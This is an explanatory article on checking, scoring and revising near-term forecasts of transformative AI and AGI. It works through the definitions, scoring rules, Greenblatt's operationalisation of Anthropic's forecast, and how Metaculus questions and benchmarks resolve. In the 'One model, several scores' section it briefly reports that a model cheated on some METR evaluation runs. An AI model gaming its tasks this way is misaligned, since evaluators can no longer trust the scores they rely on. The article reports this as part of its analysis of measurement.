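# Near-term predictions of transformative AI: how to make them checkable, score them and revise them

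## What a forecast of an arrival date says

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Company heads make such forecasts in interviews, researchers make them in surveys, and a few small groups build models to produce them. Many of the dates are now only a few years away, but the forecasts are often still hard to check, partly because of how people word them and partly because a forecast that spreads probability over many dates may not rule out any of them.

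At Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI, said that "we might have AI that is smarter than any human" by the end of the year, and "no later than next year", according to NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End*. If no such AI exists by the end of 2026, the first part of his forecast still won't be wrong, because "might" fits any probability above zero. The second part is firmer, since "no later than" excludes everything after 2027, but he named no test for "smarter than any human", and on a narrow reading chess programs passed it decades ago. Two months later, Mint's *Quote of the Day* printed the remark in quotation marks as a statement that AI "will" surpass human intelligence by the end of 2026, which, unlike Musk's own words, could be proved wrong on that date.

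More careful forecasters also write headlines that differ from their text. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) state in the title of *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the intelligence explosion, a runaway phase in which AI speeds up its own improvement, "will happen in 2027 after all". In the text, they say a "superhuman AI researcher" is likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. To know what would count against these forecasts, a reader needs to know which event the forecasters mean and what a probability of 35% or 65% commits them to.

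### Which event

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. He thought that this left a great deal to judgment, so he added a longer version with several ways to qualify:

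- AI could do, unaided, all the work of the scientists behind some other technology that drives such a transition.
- It could perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of its wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- An AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the transition itself.

Karnofsky conceded that the longer version was still "far from precise", and that neither version strictly implies the other.

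Readers tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, wrote that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and he partly blamed talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means a far milder change. To convey the scale, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On those measures, the change after the industrial revolution is much larger than the change around the Black Death or the two world wars, and no test score can establish that a change of that size has happened.

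Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The term refers to ability, regardless of the effect on society, and people differ on how much ability it requires. The AI Futures Project, the research group to which Lifland and his co-authors belong, defines AGI as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a survey by the news outlet Cybernews used a lower bar, which was AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

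AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told them to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Another survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), uses HLMI to stand for human-level machine intelligence, which it defines as machines that can together do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. Unlike the first definition, this one doesn't require machines to do every task or to work more cheaply than people.

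A consistent person can therefore hold a different date for each. Transformative AI might come before AGI, if systems that generate hypotheses and design experiments transform science while remaining worse than people at much else (Karnofsky's example). It might also come long after HLMI, because a machine that could do every job changes little until somebody uses it. Forecasters do hold several dates. In April 2025 Eli Lifland's median was 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for AGI, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In January 2026 his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's date for AGI was December 2030. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is defined as the point at which an AI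 company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A reader who took December 2030 and mid-2028 as dates for the same event would misjudge how much Kokotajlo had revised his forecast.

The wording of the event can matter more than anything the forecaster knows about AI. In the latest AI Impacts survey, which researchers answered in December 2024, the 50% date for HLMI was 2042. The 50% date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupations could not be automated for another 56 years. The surveyors say the reason for so large a gap is unclear. It need not mean that individuals contradict themselves. In the previous round, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*,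 some participants were asked about HLMI and others about full automation. Still, a survey date is of little use without the question that respondents answered.

### A probability for every date

Once the event is defined, a timeline forecast is a probability distribution over its date. If T is the date of arrival, the forecaster's probability that the event has happened by date t is the cumulative probability F(t) = P(T ≤ t). F never falls as t increases, because an event that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2035. F may level off below 100%, in which case the remainder is the probability that the event never happens.

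People usually summarize the distribution with one year, often the mode or the median. The mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. An average doesn't work because even a 1% chance of "never" makes it infinite. The median is generally later than the mode, because arrival cannot come before today but may come very late, which gives the distribution a long tail. The 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) has the same shape, with a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, and a journalist could report either year from the same curve.

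Newspapers have made the mistake of comparing a forecast's mode with a later median. When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025, his mode was 2027 but his median was already 2028, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said at the time. The following winter, several newspapers compared the old mode with newer figures of other kinds, including his new median, and reported a large retreat. If we take a bare year to mean its midpoint, as the AI Futures Project does, his median slipped by about two and a half years, while the gap between his old mode and his new median is about three and a half.

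Ana and Ben are hypothetical forecasters who publish forecasts of the same milestone on the same day, using a definition they both accept.

| Cumulative probability of arrival | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| within 3 years | 40% | 5% |
| within 6 years | 65% | 15% |
| within 16 years | 85% | 50% |
| later than 16 years, or never | 15% | 50% |

Ben's median can be read off the table: 16 years. Ana's lies somewhere between year 3, when she is at 40%, and year 6, when she is at 65%. To place it we need an assumption about what happens in between, and the simplest is a straight line. She has to climb 10 points from 40% to reach 50%, out of the 25 points she gains over those three years, so

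median = 3 + 3 × (50 − 40) / (65 − 40) = 3 + 1.2 = 4.2 years.

The median of 4.2 assumes that Ana spreads those 25 points evenly over years 4 to 6. If she thinks most of them belong to year 4, her median is earlier, but we can't tell from her three published numbers. Her probability is most concentrated in the first three years, with about 13 points on each, compared with about 8 on each of the next three and only 2 a year after that. So her most likely single year comes before her median, even though she thinks the event probably won't happen in the first three years.

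Suppose the three years pass without transformative AI. Ana gave that outcome 60%, and a single miss can refute only a forecaster who said 100%. The miss is still weak evidence for Ben over Ana. He gave it 95%, so it favours him by 95 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1, and a reader who began by trusting them equally should now lean towards Ben at about 61%. Discrediting Ana's habit of saying 40% would take repeated misses, but transformative AI arrives at most once. Suppose instead that she had made ten such forecasts about unrelated events and none had come true. If her probabilities were right, the chance of that run would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%, so one could reasonably stop listening to her.

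The same reasoning applies to the November forecast. If no AI can do all white-collar work by the start of 2028, a forecaster at the bottom of the 35–65% range will have given that outcome a 65% chance. It would prove the title wrong without refuting the forecast in the text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with the group and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". After 2027, one side will look right and the other wrong, even though their probabilities may have been quite close.

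### Scoring a yes or no

Resolution is a named judge's ruling, by stated criteria, on whether a forecast event has happened. A forecast can be scored only after it resolves. Counting correct answers is not enough because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, a hit rate depends on how hard the questions were. For example, anyone can get 100% on whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

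What forecasting researchers use instead is a proper scoring rule: a formula under which forecasters expect their best score by reporting what they believe. The two common ones are short. With p for the stated probability and o for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not):

- Brier score = (p − o)², where lower is better.
- Log score = ln(the probability given to what actually happened), where higher is better and 0 is perfect.

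Here is how both treat the question "Will it arrive within 3 years?"

| | Ana (40%) | Ben (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if no | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| Brier score if yes | 0.36 | 0.9025 |
| Log score if no | −0.51 | −0.05 |
| Log score if yes | −0.92 | −3.00 |

If the answer is "no", Ana's Brier score is 0.40 squared and her log score is ln 0.60, because she gave "no" a 60% probability. Ben scores better than Ana if nothing arrives and much worse if something does. The log score penalizes misplaced confidence more heavily than the Brier score. The Brier score can't exceed 1, but a forecaster who gave 0% to an event that then happened would get a log score of minus infinity.

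A forecaster gets her best expected Brier score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose Ana believes 40% but considers reporting 20% to look cautious. If she reports 40%, her expected score is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. If she reports 20%, it is 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.28, which is worse. In general, if she believes q and reports p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the minimum is at p = q. This would not hold if the score were the distance between p and o without the square. Ana would then expect 0.48 for reporting 40% and 0.40 for reporting 0%, and she would do best to report 0% for any event she thought less than 50% likely.

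### Why timelines resist this

Applying these formulas to real timeline forecasts runs into three separate difficulties, and curing one of them leaves the others in place.

The claim may be too loose to score. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said that by the end of 2027 it would do anything digital at a superhuman level. These predictions describe different events, and neither includes a test that would let a third party decide whether it came true. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, treats the second as the first with the date pushed back, which may well be fair. Professionals run into the same problem. In the Astral Codex Ten post, the answer from a human superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on such questions) ranged from 5% to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity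 in the wording.

Even when a forecast has a clear deadline and an exact probability, people may disagree about whether the event has happened. In October 2026, Cybernews gave 103 researchers its definition of AGI. Playtech reported that 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. This was a small online survey and the percentages are rough, but the researchers disagreed about whether AGI already existed even though they had all been given the same definition.

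A forecast of an arrival date may take decades to resolve. In May 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. That forecast has been open for a decade and may stay open until 2036. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, that won't show the forecast was wrong, because it allowed up to a 90% chance of that outcome.

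## Turning a loose near-term claim into one that can fail

Looseness is the only difficulty that forecasters can remove when they make the forecast. A claim about the arrival of AI can be loose about the event, the probability or the deadline, and any one of these can make it impossible to prove wrong. Musk's forecast for 2026 could not have failed even if he had defined "smarter than any human" precisely, because he said "might". Forecasters call the fix operationalisation, which means replacing a loose claim with observable conditions, a deadline and a probability.

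### The odds behind "could" and "we expect"

In March 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had agreed the wording, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent (1964) recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he and his staff had read the phrase as meaning much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

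Kent and a colleague first tried to assign odds to eleven phrases, but decided the distinctions were too fine and settled on five. "Almost certain" meant 93% (give or take 6 points), "probable" 75% (give or take 12), "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%. Kent kept "possible", "could", "may" and "might" off the scale. Analysts were to use these words only for events whose odds they could not estimate, and never with an adjective, as in "serious possibility". Some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, objected that he was giving language a bogus precision, and his scheme did not prevail.

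Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of how people understood phrases that express probability. They generally agreed on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but disagreed a lot about other phrases. Wark noted that analysts also convey probability less directly, through verbs such as "may", "could" and "we believe". AI forecasters rely heavily on the same verbs.

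### Four versions of one forecast

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, answered a White House request for advice on AI policy. In a summary on its website, it wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, and people usually quote this as what it told the government. The document it submitted (Anthropic, 2025) contains a weaker claim about the date and, elsewhere, a much stronger claim with a later deadline. In the summary, Anthropic credits its forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by its chief executive (Amodei, 2024), but his wording was also weaker.

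| Wording | Where | Odds on Kent's scale | Latest date allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "could come as early as 2026" | Amodei's essay | none | none |
| "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | submission | none | none |
| "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" | web summary | about 75% | early 2027 |
| "will be built during this Administration" | submission | certain | January 2029 |

"As soon as" gives only the earliest date on which something might happen, so the forecast isn't wrong if it happens later. Putting "we anticipate" before "could", as the submission does, still doesn't commit anyone to a probability. Readers had little chance of noticing that the web sentence differed from the submission. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, presented the web sentence as a highlight of the submission in *What AI companies want from Trump*.

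### Greenblatt's conditions

In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, turned the forecast into something that could fail. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he began with the event. Anthropic describes powerful AI as matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, using any digital interface that a human worker can use, and working alone for days or even weeks. The company sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". People could argue for years over whether a system that proves theorems and writes dull novels is as clever as a laureate, so Greenblatt asked instead what work such a system could take over. He inferred three conditions:

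- AI could do virtually all the research and development behind AI itself, and the field would advance at least as fast as it would with human labour.
- In most scientific fields, AI could do virtually all the research work that people at any given company or laboratory can do remotely, though not necessarily at every company at once.
- AI could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to take on perhaps a quarter or more of that work in the United States.

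Greenblatt would count the prediction as clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027. He took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, but allowed the first half to be charitable. This test doesn't settle how to score the prediction if AI meets one condition and misses the other two. He treated automated AI research as the minimum that Anthropic had predicted, and thought it should be fairly easy to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. Outsiders might have to wait longer if a company kept its best system private, and people can dispute whether even a well-specified event has happened.

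Greenblatt noted that "we expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while "could" and "pretty well on track" suggest something more like 25%. He read the claim as meaning about 50%. His own estimate was 6%, mainly because measured trends pointed to a later date. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that AI completes half the time. Greenblatt took the trend to imply tasks of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, far short of automating all the engineering in an AI company.

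With a probability from each side, a reader can work out in advance how strongly each outcome would favour one view over the other. If powerful AI arrives on time, the result favours Anthropic's view over Greenblatt's by 50 to 6, or about 8 to 1. If it doesn't, the result favours Greenblatt's by 94 to 50, or about 1.9 to 1, and a reader who had trusted both views equally would then put about 65% on Greenblatt's. Because a miss would be weaker evidence than an arrival, Greenblatt also wanted some earlier tests.

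### The checkpoints and what happened

Anthropic had published no intermediate predictions for 2026 that Greenblatt knew of, apart from Amodei's remark about code, so he derived some himself. He started from the AI 2027 scenario, in which a system at about the level of powerful AI appears in September 2027, and judged that the real world of October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025. The scenario took 27 months to get from that point to powerful AI, while Anthropic's forecast, which he dated to March 2027, left 17 months. He therefore compressed those 27 months to about 60% of their length and used the result to predict what should happen before March 2027.

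| Checkpoint | Speed-up of research engineers | Task AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | a day of an engineer's work |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | many months |

On this path, AI does virtually all research engineering by December 2026. Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like March on the path, with a speed-up of 1.75 times and AI typically managing tasks that take nearly a day.

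The best published estimate for June comes from Thomas Kwa of METR, some of whose colleagues disagree with it. Kwa (2026) started from the figure in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code as they did in earlier years. Eight times the code isn't eight times the research, because researchers also think, plan and wait for experiments. He therefore modelled research output as

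output = code^β × other work^(1 − β),

where β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor M and the other work stays the same, output rises by M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5 that is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate was a little lower, at about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than the code that matters.

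That is slightly short of "almost 3", but the result depends on β, the share of time spent coding. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The same formula would give 2.3 if coding had taken 40% of the time and 3.5 if it had taken 60%. Greenblatt's checkpoint concerns research engineering, which presumably involves more coding than research as a whole, so a higher β may be appropriate. But the estimate could also be too high, because AI may simply write longer code. In an earlier METR experiment, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task, though that estimate was very uncertain. Dividing code output by 1.8 lowers the June speed-up to about 2.1. For the first quarter of 2026, when code output was 5.8 times the old level, the formula gives 2.4 without this discount and 1.8 with it, so the March speed-up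 was probably reached.

Other figures published in 2026 seem to conflict with these. In a March survey, Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate of a fourfold gain in their own output. But self-reports should be discounted heavily: in METR's experiment, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In April, Anthropic wrote that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. This is compatible with Kwa's estimate, because progress also depends on computing power. Under a rule of thumb that Kwa takes from Greenblatt, making researchers' work 2.8 times as fast multiplies the overall pace by 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8.

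Speed in the first half of 2026 was closer to the path Greenblatt built for Anthropic than to what he himself expected. His forecast for December had probably come true by June. Kwa's estimate doesn't cover task length, however. Greenblatt proposed halving METR's measurements to approximate real work inside a company, so a two-week task, about 80 working hours, would correspond to 160 hours on METR's tests. That is ten times what he had extrapolated for the end of the year, and he warned that by then METR might not have enough hard tasks left to measure it.

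The September checkpoint looks much harder to meet. Under Kwa's formula with β = 0.5, a speed-up of 5 requires 25 times the old amount of code, but his simple extrapolation to the end of June gave a little over 10. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, but "drastically" is too vague to compare with a multiplier of 5.

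Amodei's date has become looser. In June 2026 he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI is likely if AI's scaling laws hold "for only a year or two longer". That means between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so only the near end of the range fits the original forecast, and the forecast is now conditional. In September he argued for deliberately slowing progress and said that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In late November 2026 the web summary still gave late 2026 or early 2027, so a reader who wants the company's current forecast has to choose between that date and Amodei's later one.

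### Ninety percent of which code?

Amodei's prediction about code had a much better deadline. In March 2025 he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it was writing essentially all of it. The twelve-month claim is hedged in the usual way, but the earlier one commits him to a specific percentage by September 2025. People have since argued about whose code he meant and what counts as code.

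The Information took him to mean all code everywhere and asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade him. Claude gave him an F, estimating that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that reached production. Claude's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but nobody seems to think the prediction came true on this reading.

Greenblatt took Amodei to mean only code at Anthropic, a narrower reading that he thought was the charitable one. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that employees merged into a shared codebase in October 2025. If scripts that are run once and thrown away also count, he thought the share was probably closer to 90%. Asked about the prediction that autumn, Amodei said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant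 all the company's code, he said "on many teams", "not uniformly". According to Greenblatt, some teams had reached 90%, but they were a minority. Greenblatt's estimate rests partly on private conversations with employees, so an outsider can't check it any more easily than Amodei's.

Later reports made the prediction look better but didn't settle whether it had come true. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that the head of Anthropic's coding tool no longer wrote any code himself, but that describes only one engineer. In March 2026 a blogger who had saved the prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it, decided in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei had been wrong only in being "too facile". Fortune (2026) reported that by June Anthropic was putting Claude's share of merged code at more than 80%. That was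 nine months after the deadline, and "more than 80%" may still be less than 90%. The figure also leaves Greenblatt's own forecast in doubt, because he had guessed that reaching 90% would take nine to fifteen months from the original prediction, and the fifteen months ended in June.

Greenblatt also scored the miss. He read "three to six months" as a median of four and a half months, which implied about a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six. On that reading, Amodei had given the actual outcome a probability of about 35%. Greenblatt thought he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei, meaning that he would have given the outcome slightly more than twice that probability. This is a modest penalty, and Greenblatt was more troubled by the words "absolutely true" than by the forecast.

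The share of code written by AI was also a poor thing to predict, because readers can check such a forecast without learning how close transformative AI is. When AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's committed code, employees reported that it sped them up by only 20–40%. AI makes it easy to produce code of little value, which raises its share of the lines without adding much to what engineers get done.

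### Whom the conditions bind

Anthropic doesn't have to accept Greenblatt's version of its forecast. He hoped somebody would correct him if he had misread it, and he pointed out one way he might have. If "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" leaves out the variety of minds in a large organisation, powerful AI might be able to do any single job at a company but not replace the whole research staff. Anthropic could then miss the condition on AI research and still claim to have been right. The company is even less committed to the checkpoints, because they also assume fairly smooth progress along a compressed version of somebody else's scenario. Missing the September checkpoint would be evidence against that path, but only indirect evidence against the date at the end of it.

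The exercise does bind Greenblatt, because he wrote down beforehand how he would update. If, by June 2026, AI was speeding up research engineers about threefold and usually completing tasks of several weeks, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the path, he would still move towards earlier dates, while Anthropic should probably move towards later ones. He can't now claim that he expected a fast first half of 2026 all along. An outsider's conditions also give the forecaster something specific to dispute. If Anthropic thinks these conditions are wrong, it can publish its own before July 2027. If it objects only afterwards, readers can take the timing into account.

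There is a good case for giving Anthropic and Amodei some credit anyway. As far as Greenblatt knew, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official date for AGI. Criticizing only the people who name dates encourages everyone else to stay vague, and Greenblatt worried that his own post would add to that pressure. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) says that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", which is too vague to be marked wrong. The prediction about code probably failed, but it was more useful to the public than that sentence. It seems fair to give credit for naming a date and still mark down the "absolutely true", since naming a date is separate from being right. The credit for the date should also take into account that the head of an AI company has a commercial reason to name an early one.

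### A template

A checkable claim needs five parts. The right-hand column fills them in for Anthropic's forecast, using Greenblatt's reading where he gives one, but Anthropic has not agreed to any of these entries.

| Part | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | what an observer would see, and which cases count | AI does virtually all AI research at one company, at least as fast as its staff would |
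| Judge | a named person or body with access to the evidence | an outside evaluator with an employee's access to the company |
| Deadline | the last date on which the event would count | 30 June 2027 |
| Probability | a number | 50% |
| After a miss | what the forecaster will change | admit the miss, give more weight to measured trends and publish a new date within a month |

A judge is easier to find now than in 2025, because Amodei has since proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators this kind of access. Evaluators with that access could have settled the argument over merged code by counting the code.

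Forecasters are most likely to leave out the last row, which is hard to fill in honestly. Someone who gives a prediction a 50% chance shouldn't promise to give up their whole view of AI because of one miss. But a forecaster who would change nothing after a miss should say so before the deadline, so that readers can give the date less weight from the start.

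## Deciding whether the event has happened

A forecast can name its event, judge, deadline and probability and still leave people arguing over whether the event happened. Wording that seemed exact may turn out to describe the wrong thing, or the test it relies on may stop working before the deadline. Two questions on Metaculus, a website that scores forecasts made by the public, are examples. Both ask when "general" AI will arrive and list conditions that a stranger could check.

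### A maths exam and an Atari game

In January 2020 Metaculus asked when somebody would devise, test and publicly announce the first "weakly general AI" system. An early version of the question had the stronger title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The full text, reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), requires a single system to meet four conditions that a typical college-educated person could easily meet.

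| Condition | Does it look met in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots | probably, depending on the judges |
| Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to | almost certainly |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | the score yes, the limit on training data perhaps not |
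| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play | not shown |

In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four as done, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the question requires a single model. A model from late 2026 could presumably do everything those three did, but this still has to be demonstrated.

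*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four conditions to meet because it is the only one with an opponent. Unlike an exam paper, a judge can change the questions to catch the machine out. Metaculus's administrators have read the condition as requiring reasonably well-informed judges, so fooling casual users may not be enough.

The SAT condition has become harder to satisfy as AI has improved, because developers now train models on much of the public internet, which probably contains more than the nine SAT exams the condition allows. Developers also rarely publish what they trained on. Few people doubt that current models can do the maths, but on a strict reading, even a model that would get every answer right may not qualify.

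That leaves the game, in which the player searches a partly dark pyramid for keys. Finishing the first level wouldn't prove that a system had met the condition, because a player can do so after visiting only 15 of the 24 rooms, as *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains. Programs built for exploration do find all the rooms, but slowly. In the tests reported in *TopoExplore* (2026), two such programs reached the last room in about 60% of runs, and the successful runs took a median of 42 to 43 million frames. At 60 frames a second, the question allows

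100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 60 frames = 21.6 million frames,

or about half of what they needed. These programs can't sit a maths exam either.

A general model might well meet Metaculus's condition on Montezuma's Revenge. In September 2026 an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, play through the 3D puzzle game Portal, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The software paused the game while Astra computed its next move, which Metaculus might accept, since it allows the "equivalent" of real-time play. The software also gave Astra the character's position, which would break the rule about using only the screen. Someone would have to repeat the exercise on Montezuma's Revenge under the right conditions, and AI companies have little commercial reason to test their models on an old Atari game.

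On 26 October 2026 Metaculus still listed the question as open. The median was 3 September 2027, compared with June 2028 in a copy from four months earlier, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. Some forecasters may not have updated, since that range began a month in the past, but the rules do allow a past date. The official date is the day the public could first read about the system and its capabilities, even if the judges decide much later that it qualifies. If somebody shows in 2027 that Astra meets all four conditions, the official date could be in September 2026.

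Such a system might not be generally intelligent, even weakly. Metaculus tried to ensure that it would be by requiring a "unified" system, one that can explain its exam answers and describe its progress in the game, rather than a combination of specialised programs. But a company could pass by training one language model further on exactly these tasks, without making it any better at anything else. The conditions were presumably meant as signs of broad ability, but three of them turned out to be achievable by systems that many people don't consider general. The date now depends mostly on a game that few readers of the headline know is involved.

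### A model Ferrari

The second Metaculus question, about the "first general AI system", has stricter conditions. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which lists them in full.

| Condition | Does it look met in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine | doubtful |
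| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people | no |
| Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on the question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, usually called MMLU | the average probably, every subject less surely |
| Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, counting one answer per problem | probably within reach |

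The model car looks like the main obstacle. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* records that in July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a whole humanoid robot, including hands with several fingers. That is relevant progress, but assembling a detailed kit from its instructions is a different task. A single demonstration would be enough, as it would for the Turing test if Metaculus's staff think that test well designed. The written tests are a less obvious obstacle, because errors in the answer key for one MMLU subject could keep a system below 75% there however much it knew, and companies with newer programming tests to report have little reason to run APPS.

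Metaculus's median for this question was 8 November 2030 on the same day in October. AGI could exist for years before the question resolves, because the question requires a system to assemble a model car, which cognitive work does not, so the median should not be read as a date for AGI. The question could also resolve before AGI exists. A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that its creator would not feel comfortable calling whatever system settles the Metaculus question AGI. This is weak evidence, because only a few people were betting, with play money, on how one person would feel. But the worry is reasonable, since three of the four conditions are tests that a developer can train for.

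### One model, several scores

Conditions that refer to a published measurement work only as long as the measurement gives one answer, even though they look safer because somebody else does the measuring.

In June 2026 METR reported three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures gives a longer horizon. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

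The choice of figure determines how accurate Greenblatt's forecasts look. The lowest figure for Sol is roughly in line with the 16 hours he expected by the end of 2026. The 71-hour figure is well above that but below the 160 hours that his June checkpoint for Anthropic implied, and the 270-hour figure is above both.

METR also revises figures after publishing them. Its first value for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, according to the blogger akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*. METR corrected its method in March, and the figure fell to about 12 hours. A bet that a model would pass 14 hours by the end of February would have paid out on the original figure, which METR has since replaced.

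ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, was useful as a measure for a much shorter time. When it came out in spring 2026, top models scored below 1%, and Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented it as an alarm for AGI. In September, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, scored Astra using two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with the other. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its own model.

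Both scores measure something useful. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% and calls the test saturated. Customers who buy Astra also get OpenAI's memory features, so that score is closer to what the product can do. The standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize now plans to publish both numbers for new models, but that won't settle a prediction made in April that AI would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by Christmas if the prediction didn't specify a harness.

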